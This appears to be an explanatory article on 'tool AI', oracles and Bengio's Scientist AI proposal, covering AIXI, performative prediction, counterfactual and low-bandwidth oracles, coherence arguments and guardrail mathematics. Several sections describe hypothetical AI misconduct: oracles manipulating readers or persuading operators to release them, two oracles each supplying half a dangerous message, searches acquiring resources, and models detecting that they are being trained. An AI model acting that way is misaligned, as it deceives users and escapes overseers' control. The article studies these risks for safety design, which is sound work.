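Here *q* runs over all the computer programs that would have produced the observations so far. Each is a possible description of the world. The length of *q* in bits is ℓ(q), and V(p, q) is the total reward that *p* would earn if *q* were correct. Every extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple descriptions count for most. No computer can do the whole calculation, and Karnofsky assumed that somebody had found an efficient approximation. He then proposed four steps:

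1. Write a program that calculates the best policy, prints it in readable form and answers questions about its effects. Fixed rules produce the printout and the answers, and the program has no code for carrying out the policy.
2. Run the program and question it. If the policy looks destructive, adjust the program, for example by changing the utility it maximises, until the policy looks safe and desirable.
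3. Carry out the policy by some other means.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the program reliably produces good policies, then consider automating more of the process.

The case for tool AI depends almost entirely on the printout. Even with only two possible observations at each moment, a policy covering 20 moments must handle more than a million histories. Nobody could read them all, so the fixed rules would have to select the important ones.

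A commenter suggested printing a sample of the futures that AIXI predicts. If its input included all of Wikipedia, for example, it could print likely future versions of Wikipedia, which would reveal many of a policy's effects, at least those an encyclopedia would mention. Yudkowsky thought AIXI's inner models could take any form, so no simple rule would make them readable.

### Testing or proof in advance

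Karnofsky favored this procedure mainly because he thought it would let people develop AGI by experiment, without first completing a theory of Friendliness. He had already expressed his distrust of untested theory in his first objection. He also thought ordinary developers had found it faster and safer to build a program, examine its output and revise it than to prove in advance that it would work.

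A failed test of a tool does little harm, because it produces only a bad plan on a screen. Suppose a team asks a tool 300 questions, checks the answers and finds no dangerous plans. If those questions are a random sample of the ones people will ask later, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 answers will be dangerous. That may be good enough for hospital schedules if someone checks each plan, but not nearly good enough if one bad answer could cause a catastrophe. The estimate also wouldn't cover harder questions, which people would probably start asking once they trusted the tool.

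*Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that malicious AGIs will very likely find and exploit the weaknesses of any AI system that has no mathematical proof of safety. It also proposes that AI do much of the proving. People can check a proof by machine, so they do not need to trust the AI that found it. An AI that only searches for proofs and prints them would be a kind of tool, which makes the proof-based approach and tool AI more compatible than they seemed in 2012.

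Yudkowsky's warning about proving the right thing still applies. Even with a correct proof that it always finds the plan with the shortest average wait, the hospital's program would recommend refusing new patients.

### What the analogies show

Much of the exchange under Yudkowsky's reply was about which existing software AGI would resemble. Karnofsky returned to the example of Google Maps. He could not have understood a printout of its raw calculations, but the map let him see what it recommended and roughly why. This shows that a good interface can make a complicated calculation useful to someone who does not understand its details.

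Google Maps doesn't show that a tool can present its answers clearly on every subject. Google's programmers knew in advance that the answer would be a route, and that a line on a map is a good way to show one. A commenter pointed out that a general tool would have to work out for itself how to explain a medicine, a law or a military plan, which is a much harder problem.

Yudkowsky's counterexample was the program that won the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how people would rate films. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be very hard to find out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good interfaces for understanding and improving it, but he had not checked. The example shows that accurate predictions can come from a program that is hard to explain. But the contest was for accuracy, so the example is weak evidence of how understandable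 the program could have been if its makers had aimed for that.

Yudkowsky wanted parts of his own AI to be understandable too, and expected that this might be 30% of the total difficulty. He also complained that anyone can choose a comparison that favours their conclusion, which he called "reference class tennis". He thought that AI does not come from extending ordinary software to more and more tasks. Karnofsky found it plausible that AGI would need a very different approach, but asked for detailed examples of existing programs for which the tool approach had failed and something closer to proof had been necessary.

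Another commenter suggested cryptography and the navigation software of NASA's space shuttle. A small error in either can be disastrous, and developers check extensively before they rely on the whole system. These examples show that ordinary trial and error is not the only successful way to write software. But the shuttle's programmers had years of practical debugging behind them and could say precisely what the software had to do, while nobody has an equally precise description of what a Friendly AI should do.

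Cryptography also supports some of Karnofsky's doubts. A proof that a system is secure may treat the computer as an ideal machine, leaving out how long a real one takes and the heat and radio waves it gives off. An attacker can measure these and work out the secret key, even though the proof is valid.

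## The case that a powerful tool is nearly as dangerous as an agent

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky counted four abilities that Karnofsky's program names but does not explain:

- The program has to understand what the user wants. A hospital manager who asks for shorter waits also wants the hospital to go on treating people.
- It needs a model of the world that can predict the consequences of a plan.
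- It needs a planner that finds a good plan without checking every possible one.
- It has to explain the plan to the user.

An agent needs all of these except the explanation. Yudkowsky therefore expected tools and agents to look much more alike on the inside than on the outside. Replacing `execute` with `report` stops the program from acting without approval, but the other parts can still fail in the same ways, and building `report` is a hard problem that doesn't arise with an agent.

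### Why the search method matters

Google Maps doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky wrote that if he were designing it, he would start with A* search, a standard method that gives each unfinished route a number:

f = g + w × h

Here *g* is the travel time so far and *h* is the estimated time remaining. Ordinary A* sets *w* to 1 and always extends the route with the lowest *f*. It finds the fastest route if the estimate is never too high. Weighted A* sets *w* above 1, which usually makes the search quicker but may produce a slower route. Suppose a driver can take a bridge or a tunnel, with all times in minutes.

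| Route | Time so far | Estimated remaining | Actual remaining | f when w = 1 | f when w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 40 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Tunnel | 70 | 35 | 45 | 105 | 140 |

Ordinary A* extends the bridge route and returns it, with a travel time of 100 minutes. Weighted A* extends the tunnel route, which takes 115 minutes, and stops because 115 is below the bridge route's score of 160. Both programs are designed to find fast routes and calculate the exact travel time of the route they return, but they return different routes because they search differently.

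Yudkowsky's other example was the Rubik's Cube. A program can calculate the exact result of any series of turns, but it has no perfect measure of how far a position is from solved. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. If a cube is this hard, a general AI will not find the single best answer to a question about medicine or politics. Its answer will depend both on its goal and on which answers its search finds easily.

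Suppose the hospital's program stops at the first plan that scores above 0.6. If it starts with staffing, it recommends evening clinics, which score 0.7. If it starts with the booking rules, it recommends refusing new patients, which scores 0.9. Someone who had checked only the scoring rule could not predict which plan it would recommend.

A limited search can also be a safeguard. Google Maps can only suggest routes, so its search never reaches most harmful plans. But a general tool lacks this safeguard, because it is useful precisely for its ability to search many kinds of plans.

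The Rubik's Cube example also counts against Karnofsky's idea of running the human method of prediction on faster hardware. People found a 20-move solution by doing original mathematics and writing a program that works quite differently from a brain, not by thinking about a cube in the ordinary way. Yudkowsky concluded that a tool able to beat humanity at such problems would have to do research and write code, even if it never modified itself.

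In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described two dangers of a powerful search inside a tool. The first is that the search may satisfy the user's criterion in a way nobody intended. In one of his examples, researchers ran an evolutionary search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning circuit worked as a radio, picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The second danger is that a sophisticated program might also plan how to carry out the search, and the plan could include acquiring more computers. That plan would arise during the calculation, before there was anything to display. The oscillator experiment is good evidence that a search can produce unintended solutions, but it involved no planning, so it is weak evidence about whether a search would acquire resources.

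### Explanations aimed at the reader

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend moving a pawn, but the full reason for the move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. Similarly, Yudkowsky imagined a tool that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. People might not even be able to check that the protein would fold as the tool predicts.

Programmers could tell the tool to look for an explanation that people will understand. However, this creates a second optimisation, which is aimed at the reader. Let V(o) be the score of an outcome *o*. The program displays the message *m* with the highest value of

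Σ P(o | the reader sees m) × V(o)

This is the expected-utility formula for an agent, with messages in place of actions. The program can only display text, but it now chooses the text by predicting how the reader will react.

In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter called Viliam_Bur, a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program outputs a report, marked 99.999% reliable, that he will die soon whatever he does. The patient then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

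Choosing a different V doesn't necessarily help. If V rewards accurate predictions, the program may favour messages that come true because people read them. If V rewards good outcomes, the program may favour a falsehood that leads the reader to do what it scores as good. If V rewards happiness, the program may persuade the reader to take drugs. Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure was certain.

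Karnofsky's tool avoids this formula because fixed rules produce its display. Yudkowsky thought such a tool was conceivable but would at least be hard to build. He suspected that even people choose their words by predicting their effects. Language models are some evidence against this, since a model trained only to predict text can produce a readable explanation without calculating how anyone will react. But developers rarely stop at text prediction. As Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a common further stage of training rewards a model for outputs that human evaluators prefer. This selects answers partly by their effect on the reader.

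### Effects that the report leaves out

Even an honest tool must select which effects of a plan to report. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If the AI's model of human values leaves out music, it may not list the loss as an effect. It might also recommend a plan for freeing computer storage without mentioning that the plan overwrites everybody's music. Listing every changed file would not help, because the list would include the AI's own internal files and be too long for anyone to finish reading.

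Let d(o) be the tool's description of an outcome o. If d(o₁) = d(o₂), a reader cannot tell o₁ and o₂ apart, so the requirement is that people value them about equally. Suppose the hospital's report has three headings and uses an official name for the plan to refuse new patients.

| Plan | Average wait | Staff hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral management | Much shorter | Fewer | Lower |
| Evening clinics | Shorter | More | Higher |

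Every entry in the report is correct, and referral management looks better under every heading. But no heading covers the people the hospital turns away, so the manager has no reason to reject the plan.

This is a serious objection to the idea that displaying a plan makes it safe, but it does not show that a tool is as hard to design as a Friendly agent. The tool has to identify which differences people care about, while the agent also has to weigh them against each other. If the manager notices that a heading is missing, she can add it, although she might notice only after the hospital has carried out the plan.

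### What AIXI can aim at

AIXI, Karnofsky's test case, has a related problem. It models the world with programs that may represent the world in any terms, and its formula uses only the inputs those programs predict, including the reward. Designers can replace the reward with any other quantity computable from the inputs, but they cannot simply tell AIXI to cure patients, because nothing in the formula identifies the patients inside each program.

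Suppose AIXI receives the hospital's booking database and searches for the policy that gives the shortest recorded wait. Treating people faster and falsifying the records could give AIXI identical inputs, so both policies would get the same score, even if AIXI only printed the policy rather than carrying it out.

Yudkowsky proposed a simpler version of the problem, set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. He asked how to specify an AI that tries to make gliders, given unlimited computing power and the ability to model its universe in any form. He said in 2012 that nobody had solved this.

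Karnofsky replied that Google Maps also has limited inputs, yet makes useful predictions about real journeys. That is true, but Google's programmers decided in advance which data represent roads and travel times, whereas AIXI starts with no such labels. Yudkowsky meant that people should look much harder at an equation before assuming it does what they want, not that every AI would have AIXI's difficulties. His argument defeats the plan to use AIXI as a tool, but it is much weaker against a tool whose designers have labelled the relevant parts of the world.

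### Predictions that change the outcome

A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* asked what Karnofsky's `prediction_function` assumes when it predicts a plan's result. It might assume that people carry out the plan, or only that the program displays it. It might also treat people's decision to carry out the plan as evidence about the world. For example, if hospitals usually open evening clinics when they are already overwhelmed, old records will show long waits alongside evening clinics. A program that relied on this correlation could reject evening clinics even if they shorten waits.

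Forecasts raise the same question, because people react to them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, invented 26 companies whose profits depend partly on what an oracle predicts. If nobody sees the prediction *p*, a company earns a fixed amount *b*. If people see it, the company earns

0.7b + 0.6p

If a company has *b* = 6, a prediction that it will earn 6 is correct as long as nobody reads it. If people do read it, the company earns 7.8. Changing the prediction to 7.8 raises the profit again, to 8.88. The only prediction that remains correct after people read it is 10.5. So "What will the company earn?" has at least two reasonable answers, 6 if nobody reads the prediction and 10.5 if people do.

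When a prediction affects the outcome, more than one answer can prove accurate. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle, a system that only answers questions, how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle answers 0.1, the probability of success becomes 0.1, and if it answers 0.9, the probability becomes 0.9. If training penalises squared error, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 in both cases, so the oracle has no incentive to give the answer that makes success likely. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to choose between such answers to bring about outcomes it favours, such as a world that is easier to predict.

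In other cases no answer can be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid. If the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, officials impose social distancing and few people fall ill. Otherwise they do nothing and many people fall ill. A forecaster can avoid the problem by predicting many cases if there is no distancing and few if there is. Both predictions are correct whatever the officials do, as long as the forecast affects the number of cases only through their decision.

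But Boeken and colleagues also proved that ordinary scoring rules can reward false forecasts. Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients, treatment B cures 10%, and the doctor chooses whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecasts are accurate, she chooses A, and the expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the oracle lowers its forecast for A to 5%, she chooses B, so the expected error falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the false forecast for A is never tested.

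One remedy Boeken and colleagues found is to base the oracle's score partly on how well the decision turns out for the user. This would remove the incentive in the example, since A cures more patients. But somebody would have to specify what counts as a good result for the user, which is one of the parts missing from Karnofsky's program.

### Scoring only unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. They deliberately assumed the worst about the oracle. It is extremely intelligent, it maximises reward, and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it and let it collect the maximum reward. The design works as follows:

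1. People ask for a quantity *F* that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle gives an answer *o*, and its operators shut it down before anyone sees the answer.
3. Occasionally a random event *E* hides the answer for good. An automatic system waits until it can measure *F*, then gives the oracle a reward of −(F − o)².
4. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and people read the answer.

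The complete rule is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if *E* happens and 0 otherwise, and S is the scoring rule in step 3. The oracle can affect its reward only through

E[(F − o)² | E] = Var(F | E) + (E[F | E] − o)²

When *E* happens, nobody reads *o*, so *o* cannot change *F* and the oracle cannot control the variance. The oracle gets the best score by reporting the average value it expects *F* to have if nobody reads the answer, which makes the last term zero. Manipulating people does not increase its reward, because they see the answer only when the reward is zero.

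Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way on their 26 companies. Its error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on the ones people read. For the company with *b* = 6, the trained network would predict 6, but the company would earn 7.8 after people read the prediction.

The design has other drawbacks. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if one answer in 100 is hidden, it learns from only about one question in 100. A question about a new medicine is useful only if doctors test the medicine when the answer is hidden. People also must not ask another oracle the same question when an answer is hidden, because the first oracle could then be predicting a world in which they read the second oracle's answer. The automatic judge also has to resist manipulation, which is hard to ensure against a system this capable.

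*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variation in which the oracle plans as if no one will read its answer. People could still read every answer, but they would have to trust that the oracle's planning model correctly represents a world without readers.

Heitzig raises a more basic objection. The forecast assumes that nobody will read it, which anybody reading it knows is false. This makes it a poor guide for the founder, whose prospects depend on what investors read. The false assumption is much less of a problem for a warning. If an oracle predicts a flood on the assumption that nobody reacts, the town can still use the prediction to decide to build a barrier.

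Heitzig proposes that the oracle give a set of values, which it must calculate by a rule that people fix in advance. In simple cases, the set runs from the value that would occur if the oracle gave no answer to the value that repeated forecasting eventually reaches. For the company above, that would be 6 to 10.5. This leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but a wide range may not help someone deciding whether to invest.

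### Limiting the possible answers

The low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people have approved. In the simplest version, it can answer only yes or no. Armstrong and O'Rourke thought neither word was likely to persuade anyone to release the oracle. For longer answers, the designers estimate the shortest message that could be dangerous and allow only shorter ones.

Suppose the list *L* contains five companies and the question is which share price will rise most in a week. If r(o) is the chosen company's eventual rank, the reward is

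R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

The oracle receives a reward of 1 for picking the best company, 0.75 for the next best and 0 for the worst. Each reward must depend on a single question. Otherwise the oracle could give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

The oracle gets its reward after people have read the answer, so it can still make self-fulfilling predictions. If it names a company, investors may buy the shares and make the answer correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommended asking questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle stayed silent.

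People can also limit how much information an oracle gives. If a safe message can hold 5 bits, the oracle can choose between 32 answers. Two such oracles could together choose between 1,024 answers, but each could also supply half of a dangerous message. People can prevent this by checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second, although half an answer is often impossible to check.

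The options on the list also have to be safe to carry out. If the list contains the hospital's three plans, the oracle can answer with a single word that recommends refusing new patients, with no room to explain what would happen. The restriction makes manipulation much harder, but it may also make a bad plan harder to recognise.

### How much of this requires an agent?

Karnofsky can reply that many of these examples describe an agent that can act only through what it displays. Armstrong and O'Rourke explicitly gave their oracle a reward and a reason to escape, whereas a tool that displays its calculations by fixed rules gains nothing by frightening a patient or lowering the forecast for a treatment.

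I think this is a good reply to the claim that a tool would try to deceive people, but it does little to answer the other objections.

A program without motives can still find an unintended plan, leave out the patients a hospital turns away, or score falsified records the same as real treatment.

Developers can also select for persuasion without writing it into the program as a goal. If they test several displays and keep the one whose plans users approve most often, they may end up with the most persuasive display rather than the most informative. Bengio and colleagues would forbid this kind of feedback when training a predictor. They would even forbid choosing between versions by how accurate their predictions proved after release, since that could favour a version that influences events.

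### Must capable systems pursue goals?

A more general argument for the danger of tools is that any very capable system will behave as if it maximises a utility function. Its supporters point out that a system with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Suppose a system has plan Y, prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and will pay £1 for each improvement. Somebody can charge it £1 to swap Y for X, another £1 to swap X for Z, and another £1 to swap Z for Y, leaving it with its original plan and £3 less. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function can represent any preferences that meet certain consistency conditions. Writers on AI call arguments of this kind coherence arguments.

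Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that coherence does not rule out any behaviour. Whatever a system does, one can write a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that history and 0 to every other. Google Maps maximises one such function by displaying routes, and a broken printer maximises another by doing nothing. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that coherence is therefore consistent with behaviour that pursues no goal.

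Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that the arguments still give a reason to expect some pressure towards goals. A system that cares about outcomes but has inconsistent preferences will waste things it values, so it has reason to become more consistent. This is plausible for a system that already cares about outcomes, but it is no reason to expect Google Maps to start caring about them.

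The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in 2023, in *There are no coherence theorems*. Writers on AI safety often cited theorems that supposedly prove a system must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a strategy that is worse than another available to it. Thornley argued that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for example, assume that a system can rank any two options, and do not prove that a system that can't do so risks choosing a worse strategy.

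Suppose a system prefers £1,000 for a children's ward to £999 for the same ward, but has no preference between either sum and a new scanner. It might swap the £1,000 for the scanner, then the scanner for the £999, and lose £1. It can avoid this loss by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. Its preferences are still incomplete, so no ordinary utility function represents them.

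Shah and Thornley therefore refute the claim that capability alone forces a system to pursue goals, but they do not show that capable systems will lack goals. Developers can make a system pursue outcomes by rewarding it for them, and we don't need a theorem about consistency to explain why they might want to.

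## Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no goals

If rewarding a system for outcomes gives it goals, developers could try never rewarding it for outcomes. Scientist AI is a proposal for a very capable system trained this way, which would explain and predict events without preferring any of them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a safer alternative to the agents AI companies are building.

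The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. On 3 June 2025 he announced LawZero, a nonprofit that would develop the idea, according to Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that it had $30 million in funding and over a dozen researchers. By January 2026 Bengio was much more hopeful than he had been three years earlier. He said in an interview that he was now convinced people could build AI without hidden goals, as Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported. He does not think this makes the present AI race safe, and he wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge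 dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

Scientist AI resembles Karnofsky's tool in that it reports and leaves action to others. But Karnofsky expected researchers to learn how prediction works and then program it. Bengio plans to train a neural network to predict, so he has to worry about what else the network might learn. Armstrong and O'Rorke assumed that their oracle already pursued reward, and they looked for ways to contain such a system. Bengio wants to train Scientist AI so that it never starts pursuing reward.

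### How the proposal defines agency

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three properties, each of which comes in degrees:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has almost none. An AI on an isolated computer has a few, because its operators read what it writes.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess program has it, because it favours winning over losing.
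- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

Proponents of Scientist AI define an agent as a system with intelligence, goals, and affordances (ways to act on the world). They claim that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of the system. Scientist AI is meant to be intelligent but have no goals. It would also have very few affordances, because it could only output probabilities. Restricting both goals and affordances gives some protection if one restriction fails.

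Their test for goal-directedness is quite strict. A program that learns to recognise tumours has no goal if its training rewards only accurate probabilities. If its designers count a missed tumour as twice as bad as a false alarm, the program has a preference and is therefore goal-directed. That preference alone doesn't make the program dangerous, which is why the definition also requires the other two properties.

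A language model trained only to predict text has no goals by this definition either. But it learns to imitate what people write, and people have goals, so someone can get goal-directed behaviour from it just by describing a character who wants something. Scientist AI is supposed to explain such characters without imitating them.

### Theories and answers

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Each theory T receives a weight based on the data D:

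P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−length of T in bits) × P(D | T)

The first factor is larger for shorter theories, as in AIXI's formula, and the second is larger for theories that make the data more likely. Suppose one theory takes 10 bits to write down and gives the data a probability of 0.01. Another takes 12 bits but gives the data a probability of 0.08. The longer theory's weight is 4 times smaller because of its length but 8 times larger because of its fit, so overall it is twice as large.

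The inference machine then estimates the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* by averaging over the theories:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(y | x, T)

Ordinary training doesn't require a network to average over explanations. If two explanations fit the data equally well, a network can get the same score by relying entirely on either one, and it will then be overconfident wherever they disagree. Averaging makes the answer reflect that disagreement. It also helps with ambiguous instructions, because the system can give weight to several readings.

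Most of what people write is not a reliable statement of fact, and a system that learns from text has to allow for this. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues proposed labelling the data before training. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations would be labelled as facts, and almost everything else as a record that somebody said it.

Suppose thirty nurses write that a certain pump never fails, all copying the claim from the same leaflet. A language model learns that people often write this. Scientist AI would have to explain why the nurses wrote it. It must consider that the claim may be true, but it can also consider that they all read the same leaflet. If a repair log shows several failures, the second explanation becomes more likely.

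This seems a sensible way to learn from unreliable text, though it needs evidence like the repair log. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually explain what people say better than other statements do, and they propose testing this in any system someone builds. They don't guarantee that the system would find the truth about moral claims, even if there is one.

The 2026 version also divides the work differently, between an "Explainer" that proposes statements that might be relevant to a question and a "Predictor" that estimates how likely each one is and combines the results. The Explainer's proposals can be imaginative because the Predictor checks them.

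### A guardrail that averages

A guardrail is a separate system that blocks an agent's proposed action when it estimates that the risk of harm is too high. Suppose a hospital's agent proposes updating the software on the pumps that deliver medicine to patients, and the hospital blocks any action with more than a 0.01 chance of causing serious harm. Scientist AI finds three theories about the update.

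| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update works as intended | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| It slows some of the pumps | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| It stops the oldest pumps | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Average over all three | | | 0.0536 |

A guardrail that used only the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.001 and allow the update. This guardrail uses the average across theories, which is about 0.054, and blocks the update. Over nine-tenths of that risk comes from the theory the hospital is least likely to believe.

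The calculation also shows what to find out next. If an engineer confirms that the hospital has no old pumps, the weight of that theory falls to zero. The weights of the other two become two-thirds and one-third, and the average falls to 0.004. The hospital can then install the update.

But averaging only helps if the weights are roughly right. If the system had given the theory about old pumps a weight of 0.01, and the other theories 0.66 and 0.33, the average would have been just under 0.009 and the update would have gone ahead. If no theory had mentioned old pumps, the guardrail would have missed the danger completely.

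The 2026 paper uses a slightly different rule, because harm may occur even if the system stays silent. It measures how much releasing an answer raises the log-odds of harm:

Increase = logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The same rule can apply to an agent's action if there is a safe default. Suppose one hospital's current pump software is so bad that the chance of harm without the update is 0.05. The update raises the log-odds of harm by only about 0.07. At a second hospital, where the chance without the update is 0.001, the increase is about 4. Limiting the increase to 1 would allow the update at the first hospital and block it at the second.

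This rule works best when doing nothing is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that other cases need separate analysis. A guardrail that only blocks actions can't make anyone act in an emergency.

Small risks can also accumulate. Suppose a system releases 1,000 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01. If these increases add up, the log-odds rise by 10, enough to raise a one-in-a-million chance of harm to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the whole series of answers a risk budget to address this problem, but they leave the details to later work.

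### Three uses

Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use the system as a research tool. It could generate theories about a disease and predict which experiment would best distinguish between them, just as the hospital's calculation pointed to the age of the pumps. They argue that scientific discovery would then not require agents trained by reinforcement learning.

The system could also act as a guardrail for agents built by other people. The agent would still choose and carry out the plans, so this use is not a full alternative to agents. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger safety system, which would also need independent verification and controls on operation.

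Finally, researchers could use it to help design superintelligent AI more safely. Karnofsky similarly hoped that a tool would speed up work on Friendly AI. The system's honesty matters a great deal for this use, because its users may be unable to check a design for something more intelligent than themselves.

LawZero can build a guardrail before it finishes the whole design. Its 2025 plan was to start by adapting an existing language model to generate explanations and estimate risks, and later to train a new system from scratch so that it wouldn't inherit tendencies from models that imitate people. The early guardrail would lack much of the protection that the full design is supposed to provide.

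### What the mathematics proves

The 2025 paper contains almost no mathematics. The main theorem came in 2026 and concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a chosen limit even with its guardrail in place.

Training gives each Predictor a loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the ideal Bayesian ones. Bengio and colleagues group together Predictors with similar losses. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. They prove that, at every stage of training,

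P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

The proof is that after training, the share of dangerous Predictors in each group is at most C × R, so the average over all the groups can't be higher. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. But if C is a billion, the upper bound is 1, so the theorem gives no useful limit.

The theorem requires C to be finite but doesn't show that either C or R is small, and nobody can calculate either number directly. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. This is accurate, but the conditions include most of what a sceptic would want LawZero to prove.

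For R, the argument is that serious harm would need many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). They stress that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

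The argument depends heavily on this assumption. A Predictor that underestimates every slow psychological harm could make all 10,000 mistakes because of that one flaw. If 1% of Predictors have the flaw, then 1% could make all 10,000 mistakes. The argument is therefore much stronger against an elaborate plot than against a single flaw that causes many mistakes.

The argument for C is that nothing in training rewards harm. The rarity of dangerous Predictors would not be enough on its own, since accurate Predictors are also extremely rare among untrained networks, and training finds them anyway because accuracy lowers the loss. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour dangerous Predictors only if the features that help accuracy happen to go together with coordinated mistakes. This is plausible, but only experiments could show how often it happens.

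They also prove that overconfident answers become rare with enough training. The proof assumes that the Predictor's answers approach the ideal ones, and achieving that is most of the difficulty. Even ideal answers are limited by the data and the starting assumptions, so they could miss a danger if the data contain too little information about it.

### What has been built and measured

The 2025 paper cites experiments in which neural networks learned to sample theories roughly in proportion to each theory's weight. These experiments covered narrow subjects with short theories, and the networks were much smaller than leading AI models. The results support the method but don't show whether it works for a theory of the whole world.

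The 2026 paper specifies what a system for labelling facts and claims must do but does not supply a finished algorithm, and it leaves most testing to future work. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though finding none would not prove it.

One experiment that LawZero lists tested ordinary language models, not Scientist AI. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one of these types of disturbance in training, so a model might learn to recognise that it is being trained. This is a useful warning for anyone testing AI.

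In August 2025, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation for safety benchmarks and algorithms. Bengio told The Guardian that he planned to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a system as large as the leading models. He thought a guardrail had to be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors, so a small demonstration would not show whether the method works on the most capable agents, where it is most needed.

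### Could training still produce goals?

A network might acquire goals that nobody rewarded. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this in several ways. They rule out selection by results after release and fix the data before training starts. The system also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long-term plan harder to carry out.

Each question also has only one ideal answer, given the data and the starting assumptions, so a perfectly trained Predictor could not choose an answer for the effects it would have. More computing power should bring the system's answers closer to the ideal ones, but real training will fall short, and the remaining errors could still follow a pattern.

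Bengio and colleagues formalize having no preference about the future as a condition called consequence invariance. If two futures are interchangeable under the starting assumptions, swapping them should change only the labels in the predictions. They prove that the ideal answers meet this condition.

Bengio and colleagues point out that the condition does not exclude every kind of steering. In one of their examples, a number starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. A Predictor that meets the condition can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. But it could steer the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

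A network might also contain information that it doesn't report. To address this, the design has the Explainer state its reasons in sentences and uses the probabilities of those sentences in the final answer. A false reason would then tend to conflict with the system's other answers and increase its loss. The researchers admit that a network could still contain beliefs that it can't express in words. The design removes the most obvious source of goals, but nobody has proved that goals wouldn't arise.

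### Turning a predictor into an agent

Someone could also add the goals from outside. For example, a person who wanted shorter hospital waits could write a simple program that does the following:

1. Ask Scientist AI what an agent trying to shorten the waits would do next.
2. Do it.
3. Add the results to the next question.
4. Repeat.

Tallinn raised the same possibility with Karnofsky in 2011. Bengio and colleagues agree that it would work, and that someone could do it by accident. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to check the questions and answers and withhold anything too dangerous. They also want laws and international agreements, because they do not think technical measures are enough.

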